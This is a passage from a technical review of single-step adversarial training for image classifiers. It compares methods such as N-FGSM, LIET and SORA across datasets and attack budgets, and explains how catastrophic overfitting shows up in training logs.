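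Plain FGSM training scores 37% rather than zero under this protocol because keeping the best checkpoint works like early stopping, and averaging the weights delays the collapse. The protocol therefore understates the problem, and the final weights of an ordinary run could score far lower.

On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM scores 2.7 points lower than multi-step training but takes little more than a quarter of the time. GradAlign takes three times as long as N-FGSM and is no more robust in practice. NuAT was the best fast method in the original benchmark on CIFAR-10 but failed on the two harder datasets. LIET, which removes label information from the training attack, came within half a point of multi-step training on all three datasets.

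Pan and Yao's conclusion that good single-step methods match or exceed multi-step training is clearly true only for their multi-step version without weight averaging, which scores 44.33% on CIFAR-10. Every fast method used weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with the multi-step version that also used it, which scores 50.49%. No fast method in the original benchmark reached that score on CIFAR-10, or the corresponding 26.90% on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET was ahead by 0.11 points, less than the variation between runs.

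Pan's method exceeds multi-step training on CIFAR-100 by 0.25 points, with about half the compute. The gain comes from the loss, because the reset never triggered on that dataset. Pan had to rebalance the loss's penalties, since the nuclear-norm weight that worked on CIFAR-10 gave only 11.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Pan compared more than a dozen settings by their AutoAttack accuracy. If those scores came from the test images, as the protocol implies, part of the 0.25-point lead could come from choosing the best of many settings.

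### Larger budgets, wider networks and other images

The benchmark has no results for larger values of ε, where single-step training is most likely to collapse. *SORA* compares four methods on CIFAR-10, including MultiGrad, which moves only those pixels whose gradient sign agrees across several random starts, and ATAS, which sets its step from the size of the gradients. Their accuracies under ten-step PGD were:

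| Method | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.5% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 8.9% |
| MultiGrad | 66.5% | 48.2% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 66.4% | 48.7% | 37.5% | 29.2% |
| SORA | 66.9% | 48.6% | 37.3% | 27.1% |

MultiGrad, N-FGSM and SORA are almost tied at ε = 4, so a test at a small budget gives little indication of which method will stay robust at a larger one. N-FGSM is the most robust at ε = 16, but it scores only 61.2% on clean images, compared with 67.7% for SORA.

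Changing the network or the images can also cause a collapse. On CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start scored 42.5% under AutoAttack with an 18-layer network and 0% with a wide network. N-FGSM scored 45.3% with the wide network, slightly better than with the 18-layer one, but it collapsed on the PathMNIST dataset.

An alternative to all these remedies is to add a second attack step, which brings the total to three gradients per update. On PathMNIST, two-step PGD training scored 40.8% under AutoAttack, better than any single-step method on the same network, and ten-step training scored 50.7%. On CIFAR-10, two-step training scored 42.3%, slightly less than N-FGSM. A second step doesn't guarantee robustness either, since Qin and colleagues had found none after two-step training at the same ε.

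### FGSM in fine-tuning

Plain FGSM is much more stable when a network is already robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) on five smaller datasets, after others had adversarially trained them on ImageNet. FGSM fine-tuning never collapsed at ε = 4 or ε = 8. With their main network, a Swin transformer, it took a quarter as long as fine-tuning with seven-step PGD, and the resulting robustness was on average 0.39 points lower at ε = 4 and 1.39 points lower at ε = 8. Tests with AutoAttack on two of the datasets showed similarly small differences.

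Random starts and GradAlign help considerably in training from scratch, but they made no difference here. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, plain FGSM and GradAlign both averaged 53.68% accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 8, and GradAlign took 51% longer.

When all the weights were fine-tuned on Caltech256, overfitting began at ε = 12, and at ε = 16 FGSM was 10 points less robust than PGD. Fine-tuning only the bias terms and the final layer was stable up to ε = 16, and fine-tuning only the final layer was stable even at ε = 32.

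Zhao and Bagchi suggest that restricting the trainable weights keeps the network away from the degenerate minimum by limiting how much its features can change. This fits the results for training only the final layer, since the layers that would have to make the loss nonlinear stay fixed. It can't explain why full fine-tuning is stable at ε = 8. A more likely reason is that the network is already robust when fine-tuning starts, so its loss is fairly linear and FGSM only has to keep it that way. The experiments don't show whether FGSM would be as stable on a network with ordinary pretraining.

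The type of network could also contribute. Zhao and Bagchi's example of a collapse when training from scratch uses a convolutional network. In *SORA*, a small transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM did not collapse at ε = 8 and scored 25.4% under ten-step PGD. The same kind of transformer scored 8.2% on PathMNIST, so transformers can also collapse. Zhao and Bagchi also report the highest robustness reached at any point during fine-tuning, which would hide some of the damage from a late collapse.

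### Reading a training log

Pan's plain FGSM runs on CIFAR-10 show what a collapse looks like in the numbers a developer might record:

| Number in the log | Change during the collapse | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Little change | Normal |
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% → 80% | Better |
| Accuracy under three-step PGD | Rises to 86% | Much better |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 45% → 0.5% within one epoch | Robustness is gone |

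Most people would continue after seeing the first three rows. The third is the most misleading, because PGD is supposed to be the strong test. With three steps of size 2, the attack can move a pixel by at most 6 from where it starts, and it has only two more steps to correct a bad first gradient. Pan attributes the high score to gradient masking. A short attack stalls where the loss is almost flat, while a longer one still finds the decision boundary.

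Accuracy under ten-step PGD on a fixed validation set is therefore worth measuring after every epoch. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 45%, the sampling error is about 1.6 points, so a drop of one or two points is weak evidence of collapse. By Pan's threshold, a run whose best score is 45% needs attention once it falls below 37%. The developer can then return to an earlier checkpoint or use the averaged weights if they are still robust.

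Accuracy on clean images is a useful baseline, because if a network scores higher under attack, the attack is weak. In *SORA*, a wide network trained with random-start FGSM scored 84.1% on clean images, 92.1% under FGSM and 0.1% under ten-step PGD.

Even a ten-step PGD attack can miss a failure. In one of Pan's runs without resets, the network scored 59.2% under this attack on the validation images, above the healthy runs' scores of about 55% on test images. On the test images, it scored only 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that no validation measurement can detect this kind of failure, but the network's high clean accuracy was a clue. It was 92.6%, about what an 18-layer network reaches on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, while healthy runs with the same loss scored between 79% and 81%.
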